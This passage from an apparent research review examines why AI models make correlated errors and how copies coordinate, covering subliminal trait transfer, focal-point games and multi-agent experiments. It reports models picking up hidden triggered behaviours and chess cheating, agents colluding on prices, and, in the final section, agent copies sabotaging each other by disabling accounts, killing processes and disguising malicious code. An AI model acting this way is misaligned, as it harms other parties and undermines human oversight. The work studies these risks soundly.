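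The method's arithmetic has a similar effect in less extreme cases. A standard fit sets each question's difficulty so that the predicted number of correct answers matches the actual number, which makes the residuals on each question add up to about zero across the models. For m similar models, this forces the average correlation between pairs to about −1/(m − 1), which is close to zero for hundreds of models whatever they have in common. Zinner's median covers only the 4% of pairs with enough shared questions, so the rule does not fix it exactly. Still, a median near zero is weak evidence that the models' training had no common effect.

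Jo and colleagues demonstrated the problem with real models. When they analyzed OpenAI's models alone, the adjusted correlations were no more than noise. Correlations among the OpenAI models appeared as they added other developers' models, because the researchers could then distinguish questions that were hard in general from those that were hard only for OpenAI's models. They also trained 40 random forests, a type of statistical model, to predict people's incomes. These too seemed unrelated until the researchers added models of other types.

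Jo and colleagues also proved that for any pattern of right and wrong answers, some set of hidden question properties would make the models look independent. A researcher who allows enough such properties can therefore explain away any correlation. They concluded that a claim of monoculture makes sense only relative to a chosen baseline and a chosen group of models.

In terms of the equations for programs with a common base model, the adjustment removes the variance in difficulty that all base models share, including any part that comes from overlap in their training data. If every developer's data contains the same popular misconception, questions about it will be hard for every model, and the adjustment will treat the shared errors as an effect of difficulty. Researchers could instead measure difficulty by human error rates, but they would have to choose which people to use, and those people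 may have learned the same misconception.

### Shared seeds, prompts and inputs

Isolated models can share more than their training and the questions. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) ran single models through a test many times and looked for groups of questions that they tended to get right or wrong together. It detected no groups when each answer had its own random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. Groups appeared when all the questions in a run shared a seed, because a random draw that tipped the model toward answer "B" on one question also tipped it toward "B" on others. Giving every question in a run the same worked examples also produced groups. In one model, this happened because it copied the letters of the examples' answers.

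Ali then compared 24 models on 500 questions. Apart from differences in overall ability, the largest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters. It depended mostly on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which chose "A" in 81% of its replies. When Ali moved the options to different letters, the pattern followed the letters rather than the questions. A researcher who saw only which answers were right might have mistaken this pattern for shared gaps in knowledge.

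After Ali counted only questions that a model got right in every arrangement, little common structure remained. Much of what remained came from two pairs of near-duplicates, successive releases of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and of Meta's Llama-3-8B. Of all 276 pairs, these two had the most similar errors after adjustment for model skill and question difficulty. This may help reconcile the findings about developers. Models from the same company are not always closely related, since one company may train several quite different models. Close relatives can therefore be very similar even if models from the same company are not, on average, unusually similar.

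Giving models the same input can also make them fail together. Zinner's follow-up study, *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake* (2026), gave eight AI services tasks containing planted errors. Either all eight received the same error, or each received one drawn at random from the same pool. The average failure rate barely changed (59.2% with separately drawn errors, 59.9% with a shared one), but the share of tasks on which all eight failed rose from 4.6% to 7.0%. The analysis departed from the plan and skipped a required check, so the study did not meet its own criteria for a confirmed result, and the increase needs replication. In Zinner's earlier study, severely conflicting instructions had a larger effect, making joint failure about four times as common.

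### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues (2025) varied the ancestry of models directly. They told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded outputs that contained anything else and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student then often named the owl as its favorite animal, an effect the researchers called subliminal learning. According to *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), the preference passed to students with the same base model as the teacher but not to students with a different one. For example, it did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

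Hard questions cannot explain the experiment's result. If students with different base models learn from the same numbers and only one acquires the preference, a difference between the students must be the cause. The experiment does not measure how often models make the same mistakes.

Cloud and colleagues propose that a preference shifts the teacher's weights slightly from their starting point, and that the numbers the teacher writes carry traces of that shift. A student that starts with the same weights and learns to imitate the numbers shifts in a similar direction, and so acquires the preference. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) provides some support. It compares two variants of the model OLMo-3-7B by finding the direction in each one's internal activity that corresponds to a trait. Each variant's direction made the other's number lists easier to predict, but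 this did not hold between different model families.

Later work shows that a common origin helps but is not necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used families of small models whose developers had varied one part of the training at a time. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table gives their results for the Pythia models with 160 million weights.

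| What teacher and student have in common | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The gain is the increase in the probability that the student names the teacher's animal. The medians leave out less successful runs, so they exaggerate the typical effect, especially in the lower rows. In a second family of models, the median gain was 9.6 points when the teacher and student were the same model and between 2.1 and 3.4 points otherwise. Preferences also passed weakly between models with different architectures.

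Identical weights mattered much less when students learned from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next word. With this training method, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for pairs with the same base model. Developers often use the method to train small models from large ones, so a teacher's quirks may spread to models with a different base.

Researchers have disagreed about how robust subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reproduced it in Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1. The effect vanished when the researchers fine-tuned all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small add-on to the model. It also usually faded when the student's standing instructions in the test differed from those in training. One student named the wolf in 98% of its answers when the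 instructions matched, but in only 13% when the test left them out, close to the 9% of an untrained model.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute the conclusion that LoRA is necessary. With about 26,000 number lists, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. But full fine-tuning also passed on the preference when the researchers supplied far more data, and Tang and colleagues found the effect in a fully fine-tuned model too. That conclusion therefore looks wrong, but the sensitivity to instructions remains. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models.

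The effect extends to traits with more serious consequences than a favorite animal. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student with the same base model, trained only on numbers from the teacher, answered 23.5% of prompts with women's names in French and none of those with men's names. Another student, trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at chess, tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. The French example is more worrying for joint failure because a hidden rule like this could pass ordinary tests and then take effect in many related models when they all received the same trigger.

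## Experiments that reward models for matching or differing

Tests of isolated models measure how alike the models are when they have no incentive to match or differ. To find out whether models also coordinate, researchers have to give them a reason to do so and see whether their answers change. These experiments are based on Schelling's work on focal points. In one game from *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), two people each call heads or tails and win a prize if their calls match. Standard game theory gives them no reason to prefer either call, but real players often win by choosing heads.

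In a 1994 experiment based on this idea, Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden asked some people simply to give an answer and rewarded others for giving the same answer as a partner. People might agree because the same answer comes to mind first, which economists call primary salience. They might instead choose what they think will come to their partner's mind (secondary salience), or look for the one answer that stands out, such as the Eiffel Tower as a place to meet in Paris (Schelling salience). Primary salience is a common cause, while the other two are forms of tacit coordination.

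### Picking, matching and differing

Ballestero and colleagues ran a similar experiment on 16 language models and 301 people in the United States. They asked for one example from each of 12 categories: an athlete, a car manufacturer, a city, a color, a disease, a flower, a food, a shape, a letter, a month, a positive number and a character trait. In the picking arm, any valid answer would do. In the matching arm, they told each model that another language model was answering at the same time and that it would receive a reward only if both gave the same answer. In the differing arm, it would receive the reward only if the answers differed. Each model answered every question 50 times in each arm, with no memory shared between answers, giving 28,800 responses in total. Each person took part in only one arm and could win a $1 bonus.

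The researchers measured similarity by the agreement rate, the probability that two independent agents give the same answer. If one agent gives answer a with probability p(a) and the other gives it with probability q(a), then:

agreement rate = sum over all answers of p(a) × q(a)

For example, a model that names Tokyo 60% of the time and Paris 40% agrees with a copy of itself 52% of the time (0.36 + 0.16). It agrees with a model that always names Paris 40% of the time.

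Differing should be easy and matching hard for an agent that can randomize. If it picks a letter of the alphabet at random, it will match its partner only 1 time in 26, whatever the partner does. But two copies of a deterministic program given the same input will always match, even when the goal is to differ.

| Average agreement rate | Picking | Matching | Differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14% | 31% | 4% |
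| Models paired with a copy of themselves | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Pairs of different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with a copy | 61% | 85% | 12% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet with a copy | 89% | 79% | 26% |
| Gemma3-27B with a copy | 92% | 92% | 93% |

With no incentive to match or differ, copies of a model agreed about four times as often as people did, and even different models agreed more than twice as often as people, a pattern called primary monoculture. The models also agreed more when the prompt rewarded matching and less when it rewarded differing, which is called strategic monoculture. They were much better than people at matching and much worse at differing. Pairs that agreed often with no incentive also tended to agree often under the other two conditions, so a strong baseline similarity helped them match and made it harder for them to differ.

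The comparison between arms is flawed because the prompts for matching and differing told the models to think thoroughly, and the picking prompt did not. Ballestero and colleagues later repeated the picking arm with that instruction, using the 14 models still available. Agreement between copies fell from 57% to 45%, even though the models still had no incentive to differ. These models averaged about 73% in the matching arm and 26% in the differing arm. The incentive to match therefore had a larger effect than it first appeared to, and more than a third of the apparent effect of the incentive to differ came from the extra thinking.

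Averages also hide large differences between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded strongly to both incentives, while Gemma3-27B's agreement rate hardly changed. This suggests similarity without any strategic response, but the agreement rate alone cannot establish that, because all the copies could have moved together to the same unusual answer. Something similar did happen across the models as a group when the goal was to differ: 30% of the months they chose were September, and 20% of the shapes were pentagons.

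Claude 4 Sonnet agreed with itself less often when the prompt rewarded matching than when the prompt only asked it to pick. This may also be an effect of reasoning. The model wrote no reasoning in the picking arm and about 4,000 sentences of it in the matching arm, and a model that considers more options may settle on different ones in different runs.

### How models find a common answer

The models' answers are some of the best evidence of strategy. When the models just picked a positive number, they named 7 in 37% of responses, 42 in 33% and 1 in only about 6%. In the matching arm, they named 1 in 79% of responses. Neither a habit of naming 7 nor a simple prediction that the partner will pick its favorite number can explain this, since both would favor 7. The models had apparently switched to a number that stands out because it comes first, which fits Schelling salience.

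Ballestero and colleagues also studied the reasoning that models wrote before answering. They had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sort the texts by main strategy without telling it which arm each text came from. Texts from the picking arm mostly mentioned no strategy or the first answer that came to mind. In the matching arm, the share of texts about what a partner would choose, or about what stands out, rose by 68 percentage points, although agreement rose by only 14 points. In the differing arm, models often wrote that they should choose something obscure. They tended to reason correctly about the task even when they failed at it. The written reasoning changed in the same direction as the choices, though such reasoning can mislead.

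Copies did not fail to differ for lack of possible answers. When the researchers asked each model to list 100 valid answers and then choose one at random, copies agreed 12% of the time, which is less than half the rate in the differing arm but three times the rate for people. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, reduced agreement between copies in all three arms, so it also made matching harder. Even at the highest temperatures, the models matched more often than people and differed less often.

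More reasoning does not necessarily help models find a focal point. Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The prompts asked the model to pick an answer, guess what another participant would choose, or coordinate with a partner. In the main comparison, which covered seven open models, the models agreed more than people did when simply picking. This lead narrowed in the other two conditions, and people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions, where the models too often chose middle options and missed cultural cues. When asked for the most culturally relevant option, the models did as well as people or better.

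In the same study, GPT-oss-120B did no better, and sometimes worse, when it reasoned for longer. It often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on the list. The researchers had shuffled the options, so two copies that saw them in different orders would give different answers this way. Ballestero and colleagues avoided the problem by asking open questions.

Neither study shows what models would do when a lot depends on matching, since naming a color is a toy problem. The reward in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment was also only a sentence in the prompt, so a model may have followed it as an instruction rather than pursued it as a goal. Training models on such rewards might produce stronger coordination or a different kind. The main data date from November 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

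### What a model believes about its partner

Changing the incentive shows that a model responds to the game, but not that its choice depends on what it expects of its partner. A model could learn the rule "name something famous when the task is to match" and apply it without considering the partner. Ballestero and colleagues therefore also changed the description of the partner. Telling models that they were playing an identical copy raised agreement by 1.7 points in the matching arm and lowered it by 2 points in the differing arm. Telling them that the partner was a person had even smaller effects. The models' written reasoning reflected the new description, with more talk of randomizing when they had to differ from a copy, but their answers barely changed.

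Beliefs about the partner matter more in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar the other player was to them, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Without this information, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. The researchers changed the belief directly, as the test for coordination requires, and most models' behavior changed with it.

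In many of their written arguments, the models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Let s be the probability that the other player chooses as the model does. Most often, the models assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. Cooperating then earns 3s points on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better if s is above 1/3. In a few cases, models assumed that the other player would otherwise do the opposite. Defecting then earns s + 5(1 − s) on average, and cooperating is better only if s is above 5/7, or about 71%.

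Not every model reasoned this way. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity, often arguing, as a causal decision theorist would, that it could not affect the other player's decision. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when similarity was 80%, but it never cooperated at 100% similarity. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, so merely mentioning similarity may account for part of the effect. The percentages are rough because each setting had only ten samples.

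Believing that the partner is a copy can also do harm. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which one player, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog and the other, Bob, has to guess which it is. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, or she can give up 5 points to remove a wall and let Bob see the animal, which guarantees a net gain of 5. Removing the wall is the best choice because the players have never agreed on what the light means.

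GPT-5.2, playing Alice, removed the wall about 75% of the time. When told that Bob was an identical instance of the same model, it removed the wall only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned on the light, whichever animal it saw, so Bob could not learn from the signal which animal was there. Several models seemed to assume that a copy would share their idea of the "natural" code, but they had no consistent idea of it themselves. Being told that the partner was a copy helped slightly in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, possibly because most questions there had an obvious answer on which copies could converge.

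Newer models can do much better, at least when they have time to prepare. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write programs that play cooperative games with unknown partners. The models could test a program only against itself. The researchers then paired programs from independent runs. On one kitchen layout in the game Overcooked V2, agents trained by playing with themselves scored 195 points with their own training partners but 40 with agents from other training runs. Programs by GPT-6 Astra scored 213 with themselves and 211 with programs from other runs. Programs by different developers' models also worked well together.

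Hayler and colleagues had found that programs by earlier models coordinated badly, but those models had to write each program in one attempt. The improvement may therefore come partly from the chance to test and revise. Some of the new programs also watch their partner and adapt during the game, so their success is not all due to predictions made in advance. When two programs are by the same model, the scores also don't show how much of their success comes from the model's coding habits and how much from deliberate planning for an unfamiliar partner.

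### Dividing work between copies

Several studies confirm that copies of a model match each other more easily than they differ. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that the other players were running the same model and had them play single rounds without communication. They compared the results with a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. A score of 1 is the best possible joint result, 0 matches the worst symmetric equilibrium, and −1 is the worst possible joint result.

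In the simplest game that rewards two players for choosing different options, the equilibrium is for both to choose at random between two options, which succeeds half the time and scores 0. Two copies that always make the same choice score −1. Several small open models scored below −0.5 in games of this kind, although they scored above 0 when the goal was to match. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, the two most advanced models in the study, beat the equilibrium in nearly all the two-player games. The researchers did not test these two in games with four to six players because of the cost. In those larger games, most of the open models did worse than the equilibrium once each player had three options. The study had no condition in which the models knew nothing about their partners, so it cannot show how much knowing that they were playing copies contributed to the results.

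*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined why copies of a model make the same choice when they need to differ. In the basic task, two instances of one model must collect eight balls in ten steps without exchanging messages. In one version, an instance gets a ball only if the other does not choose it in the same step. If both instances follow the same probabilities over K balls and choose independently, the chance that they choose different ones is at most 1 − 1/K, or one half when two balls are left. Models usually do worse than this limit because both instances prefer the most obvious ball. At temperature 0, the pairs never completed the task, even when the researchers called one instance the leader and the other the follower.

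Asking each instance to predict the other's choice helped somewhat, but the predictions were right only about 30% of the time when the instances had to choose different balls. They were right more than 90% of the time when both had to choose the same ball, a task the instances could succeed at without predicting. As in the El Farol problem, two copies that make the same prediction also respond to it in the same way, so they still choose the same ball.

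Yuan and colleagues told each instance to work out from the scene how to divide the whole task, then take the part that fits its role. Across their test scenarios, the success rate was 99.6% with this method, compared with 71.1% for instances that predicted one another. A label such as "leader" is useful only if both instances connect it to the same plan. Like the ten numbered instances that divide ten steps, these instances may not be coordinating, because each could follow the method without forming any expectation about the other.

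### When copies use the same source of randomness

Agents that must not all act alike could avoid doing so without a plan by choosing at random. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, found that models often base their "random" choices on numbers in their prompts. They put four instances of a model in a group and asked each to decide, without communicating, whether to take part in an activity. The group's goal was for the share taking part, f, to be close to one third, and its loss was (f − 1/3)².

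With four agents, the loss is lowest, at about 0.007, when exactly one takes part. If each agent takes part independently with probability 1/3, the average loss is about 0.056. The prompts also contained an identifier, a long string of digits and letters, but no instruction to use it. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash generally treated it as a number and took part if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range.

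This rule works well when each agent has its own random identifier, with losses between 0.041 and 0.051. When all four agents in a group had the same identifier, they all made the same choice in 91% of GPT-6 Sol's groups and 88% of Gemini's, compared with about a fifth of groups if the agents had chosen independently. The average loss rose to about 0.2, which is worse than if no agent had participated. The agents still participated at about the right rate overall, so testing agents individually would not have revealed the problem.

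This correlated failure required both a common rule and a common number for the rule to act on. With identical prompts but no identifier, GPT-6 Sol's groups were unanimous only slightly more often than independent agents would have been. The failure occurred even though the group's goal called for the agents to make different choices.

Separate identifiers can also cause problems. One widely used type begins with the time of its creation, and all identifiers of this type currently fall in the lowest third of the range. More than 90% of agents took part when given these identifiers. Using models from different companies might not help either, because GPT-6 Sol and two Gemini models made the same decision in 91% to 95% of cases when they saw the same identifier. The researchers did not test groups that mixed models.

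Explicitly telling agents to choose at random and independently of the others reduced the problem but did not remove it. Groups of GPT-6 Sol agents with a shared identifier were still unanimous 61% of the time, and Gemini groups 69%, compared with 18% and 40% expected from independent agents with the same participation rates. Giving each agent its own random number worked much better. In all 768 answers from three models, including these two, agents then took part exactly when their number was below one third.

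## Experiments with groups of interacting agents

In most of the experiments described so far, agents chose without seeing what the others had done. When agents can see one another's choices or the results, both common causes and mutual adjustment affect their behavior. Each round of choices also affects what the agents learn next, so a small initial similarity can grow. To separate the two causes, an experimenter has to change one and hold the other fixed, for example by cutting a channel between the agents without changing their model or instructions.

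### Following the majority

Experiments can limit the role of common causes by giving agents no reason to prefer any answer. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes such an experiment by Giordano De Marzo of the University of Konstanz and colleagues, who used ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families. Each agent in a group started with one of two meaningless options. One at a time, agents saw what all the others had chosen and chose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and were not prompted to agree.

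Most models tended to switch to the more popular option, so a small majority could grow until the whole group agreed. The strength of this tendency varied between models and determined the group size above which agreement became very unlikely. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet still agreed at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested.

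These agents coordinated in the minimal sense that each one's choice depended on the others' choices. Öz cautions that this does not show that they intended to cooperate. The tendency to follow a majority presumably comes from training, so all copies of a model have it, but it produces agreement only when they can see one another's choices. Testing the agents in isolation might reveal no common preference and fail to predict what the group would do.

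### A game that identical agents lose

Other tasks require agents to differ. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had a group of ten GPT-4.1 instances each guess a whole number from 0 to 50. The guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and did not know the size of their group. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

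Suppose the target is 246 and all ten agents search in the same way, always guessing the middle of the remaining range. They first guess 25 each, for a total of 250, which is too high. They then drop to 12 and work their way up through 18, 21 and 23 to 24. They get stuck there because ten identical guesses can only add up to a multiple of ten, such as 240 or 250. To reach 246, six agents could guess 25 while four guess 24, but nobody tells the agents which of them should guess which number.

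Riedl compared three prompts, with 200 groups for each. The first explained the game and recommended the search method above. The second also gave each agent a persona, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. The third kept the personas and asked each agent to consider what the others might guess and to complement them. Success rates did not differ significantly across the prompts, so only the pattern of guesses could reveal a difference in coordination.

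To look for such a pattern, Riedl measured synergy. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, explain the idea by dividing the information that two sources carry about something into four parts:

total information = redundant + unique to the first + unique to the second + synergistic

If two people read the same thermometer, their information about the temperature is redundant, since either reading is enough. If only one of them looked, the information is unique to that person. Synergistic information is available only from both sources together. For example, if two people each toss a coin, seeing one coin gives us no information about whether the two match, but seeing both settles it.

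Synergy requires some difference between agents because, as Riedl and Rosas point out, perfectly synchronized copies can supply only redundant information. The agents need not take account of one another, as the coin example shows. In the guessing game, the agents' combined guesses determine the feedback, which affects everyone's next guess. The combined guesses can therefore help predict the next round even if each agent only follows the feedback.

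Riedl used two shuffling tests to find out where the synergy came from. The first swaps guesses among the agents within each round, which keeps the round's total the same but removes consistent differences between agents, such as one agent's tendency to guess low. If synergy falls, it depended on which agent made each guess. The second shuffles the guesses in time, so a fall in synergy means that it depended on the order of events.

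The timing test is the less conclusive of the two. According to its most detailed description, the test moves short blocks of rounds for all agents together, so guesses made in the same round stay matched. Agents that only reacted to the same feedback could also pass such a test. Riedl therefore added a comparison with simulated agents that follow the search method but ignore one another.

| | Basic prompt | With personas | With personas and a request to consider the others |
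|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs of agents | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Do three agents' guesses help predict the group's next error? | No | No | Yes |
| Is there synergy beyond that of the simulated agents? | No | No | Yes |
| Is there synergy after removing each agent's trend over time? | Yes | Yes | No |

The last two rows come from a version of the analysis that sorts guesses into three sizes instead of two. Riedl considers the comparison with simulated agents the stricter test, and only the third prompt passed it. But the simpler adjustment in the last row reverses the result, which Riedl attributes to sparse data. As with the adjustments for question difficulty, the conclusion depends on the baseline.

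The agents' written reasoning gives some further support. One agent with the third prompt chose a middle number because clever teammates would "flank me with 8 and 10". But the prompt had told agents to think this way, so the experiment is better evidence that instructions can produce mutual adjustment than that agents adjust to each other without such instructions.

Personas may be the more useful part of the prompt. In Riedl's tests of other models, they raised the success rate from 60% to 75% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 51% to 71% for Qwen3. Also asking the agents to consider the others lowered these rates to 71% and 58%. Qwen3 often got stuck reasoning about what the others were doing, and Riedl had to tell it to repeat its last guess if it kept reconsidering. Giving copies of a model different contexts weakens one reason for them to act alike, and it doesn't require them to predict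 each other.

Human groups avoid overcorrecting partly because some members don't change their number. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared several older models with people playing the same game in groups of 2 to 17. In half the games, players learned the exact size of the error. If a group of ten is 20 too low and every member adds 20, the new total is 180 too high. On average, human groups corrected about 77% of an error, while model groups corrected about 139%, so their totals tended to swing back and forth. In the largest human groups, 19% of players kept the same number for an entire game, which left fewer people to adjust, but no model did this.

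Mixing models did not help. When players learned the exact error, mixed groups of four or more never found the target within the 15 rounds allowed. Different models seem to share the tendency to overreact, so a company that bought agents from several vendors might still have this problem.

### Too many agents asking at once

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* applies the El Farol problem to groups of three or four agents. In each round, an agent decides whether to request a unit of a limited resource. It gains a point if it makes a request and there is enough for everyone who asked, or if it makes no request and the others ask for more than is available. Otherwise it loses a point. Agents see how many requests were made in recent rounds but cannot communicate.

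In one setup in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, four agents each decided whether to use a resource with capacity for two. Groups of larger models, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for smaller models and an expected 31.25% if each agent had tossed a coin. The paper concludes that more capable agents can do worse as a group, but acknowledges that the runs also differed in other ways, including the personalities in the prompts.

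Those personalities had a large effect, which shows that one sentence in a shared prompt can be a powerful common cause of agents' behavior. When the resource had room for one agent, groups of three overloaded it in 25% of rounds if all were told to be cautious, 81% if all were told that patterns repeat, and 89% if all were told to be optimistic.

The paper's data suggest that the overloads happened simply because the optimistic agents made requests too often. The paper instead attributes them to the extra variance that comes from correlated decisions, but in the groups of three, the agents' choices were almost uncorrelated from round to round, with typical correlations of about 0.14 or less. (This figure may be slightly too low, because the calculation counts an agent that always makes the same choice as uncorrelated with the others.) Three independent agents that each make a request in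 79% of rounds would also cause an overload 89% of the time.

The agents also adjusted poorly to one another. If two agents each request the resource 79% of the time, a third would win about 62% of rounds by always staying away, but only about 4% by always asking. An agent that responded well to the attendance figures would therefore have stayed away much more often. In this experiment, the damage came from a shared tendency to request the resource, which interaction did not correct.

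Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a report on several experiments with Claude models, describes a more extreme overload. Agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. The agents may have each had the same idea separately, or each may have sped up because the others were crowding it out. To find out, researchers would have to vary the competing traffic an agent faces and see whether its request rate changes.

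### Copies that make the same first choice

The cause is clearer in some of Anthropic's other results. In an experiment on building a computer game, 30 agents running the same model started work at the same time, and 18 of them named their branch (a separate working copy of the code) "mvp-game-loop". In a fiction workshop, several agents across several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", though nobody had suggested a subject. An agent gains nothing by giving its branch the same name as another agent's, so shared training and instructions are the likely cause.

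Communication did not always make the agents' behavior more varied. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to work together and each build something impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have learned from one another's mistakes. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, all the agents settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's score.

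Other groups did divide their work. Anthropic gave 45 agents an identical prompt, a shared forum and 15 software projects to search for security flaws. The agents built tools and specialized in different kinds of flaw. Those using Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents that each searched an assigned part of the code alone. The comparison is uneven because the self-organizing group used about four times as much computation and could search anywhere. In the code that the separate agents searched, the two methods were about equally efficient. The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so letting agents organize themselves at least changed where they looked.

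Agents can also avoid conflict by working separately. In the game-building experiment, groups using Claude Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 proposed many code changes that they never managed to merge. Groups using Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but largely because each agent stayed in its own files. Of the five models, only Sonnet 5 had both a high merge rate and substantial work on shared files. A low rate of conflict is therefore weak evidence that agents are coordinating well.

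Discussion can even strengthen an error that comes from shared information. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favored the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favored the right one. Groups using Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups using other models only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right, so the groups failed because they settled on what everyone already knew, not because the models reasoned poorly about the evidence.

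### Removing the channel

Cutting off communication is the most direct test of whether a pattern of behavior depends on it. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a market where they all sold the same good, paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximize their own profits. When the agents could communicate through a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

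Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents still matched one another's prices to the penny, using a public board that listed every seller's price. They could still have signaled to one another through the board, by raising a price and waiting to see who followed.

Anthropic describes the matching as collusion, but equal prices alone do not prove it. Sellers with the same costs also end up charging the same price, close to cost, when they compete fully. Anthropic does not report how high the matched prices were, which would help distinguish collusion from competition. Hiding the board, or showing each agent false prices for its rivals, would test whether the agents were responding to one another. Simpler algorithms that learn to set prices by trial and error raise the same problem in real markets.

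A cleaner test comes from *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, in which four agents unknowingly share a data store and two of them hold complementary halves of a calculation. Agents had either the shared store or a private one that looked the same, and both conditions were run in two separately written versions of the software. With the shared store, both GPT-6 Astra agents in the pair gave the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version and 47 of 50 in the other. With private stores, they never did. The model, instructions and tools were the same in both conditions, so the success depended on information passing through the store.

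The agents do not seem to have written for one another's benefit. In every run, at least one of the two GPT-6 Astra agents saved an intermediate result, whether the store was shared or private, as one would expect if they were making notes for themselves. And of the 381 agents that needed a partner's result and read another agent's entry, only 21 mentioned another party in their recorded reasoning.

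An ordinary instruction largely determined whether agents received the information. The original prompt told them to check their workspace again before submitting an answer. When the researchers removed this instruction, the number of runs in which any GPT-6 Astra agent read another's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50 in both versions. Every agent looked at the store at the start, when it was empty, but without the instruction, none listed its contents again after its partner had written something. A developer could add or remove such an instruction without realizing that it affects whether agents share information.

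Claude Sonnet 5 rarely succeeded with the shared store because its agents seldom wrote anything down. They were willing to use other agents' work. When the researchers placed the missing halves in the store beforehand, both agents in the pair gave the right answer in 48 of 50 runs in one version and in all 50 in the other.

Similarity can also look like communication. In an earlier test with different wording, agents using GPT-5 nano read entries by other agents in 17 of 50 runs. In 61 of the 76 such reads, the agent was returning to a label it had used itself, often a generic one such as "calc", and another copy had since overwritten the entry. The copies had picked the same labels, much as Anthropic's agents picked the same branch name. None of these runs produced a correct joint answer. A monitor that counted every such read as communication would have overestimated how much the agents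 were working together.

### Copies with conflicting tasks

Anthropic tested whether shared weights are enough to make agents cooperate when their instructions conflict. Three instances of the same model, each on its own machine, were told to rewrite the same program on a fourth machine, each in a different programming language from the others. None knew at first that the others existed.

Instances of every model tested quickly concluded that someone was deliberately obstructing them, and began to sabotage one another. They disabled other agents' accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. The agents came into conflict because their instructions differed, and they fought in the same way because they shared a model.

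Anthropic ran this test 120 times with each model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent locked the others out and then let them back in. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or remained unsettled after four hours. The experiment did not include groups that mixed models, so it cannot show whether copies of a model are more or less hostile to one another than to different models.

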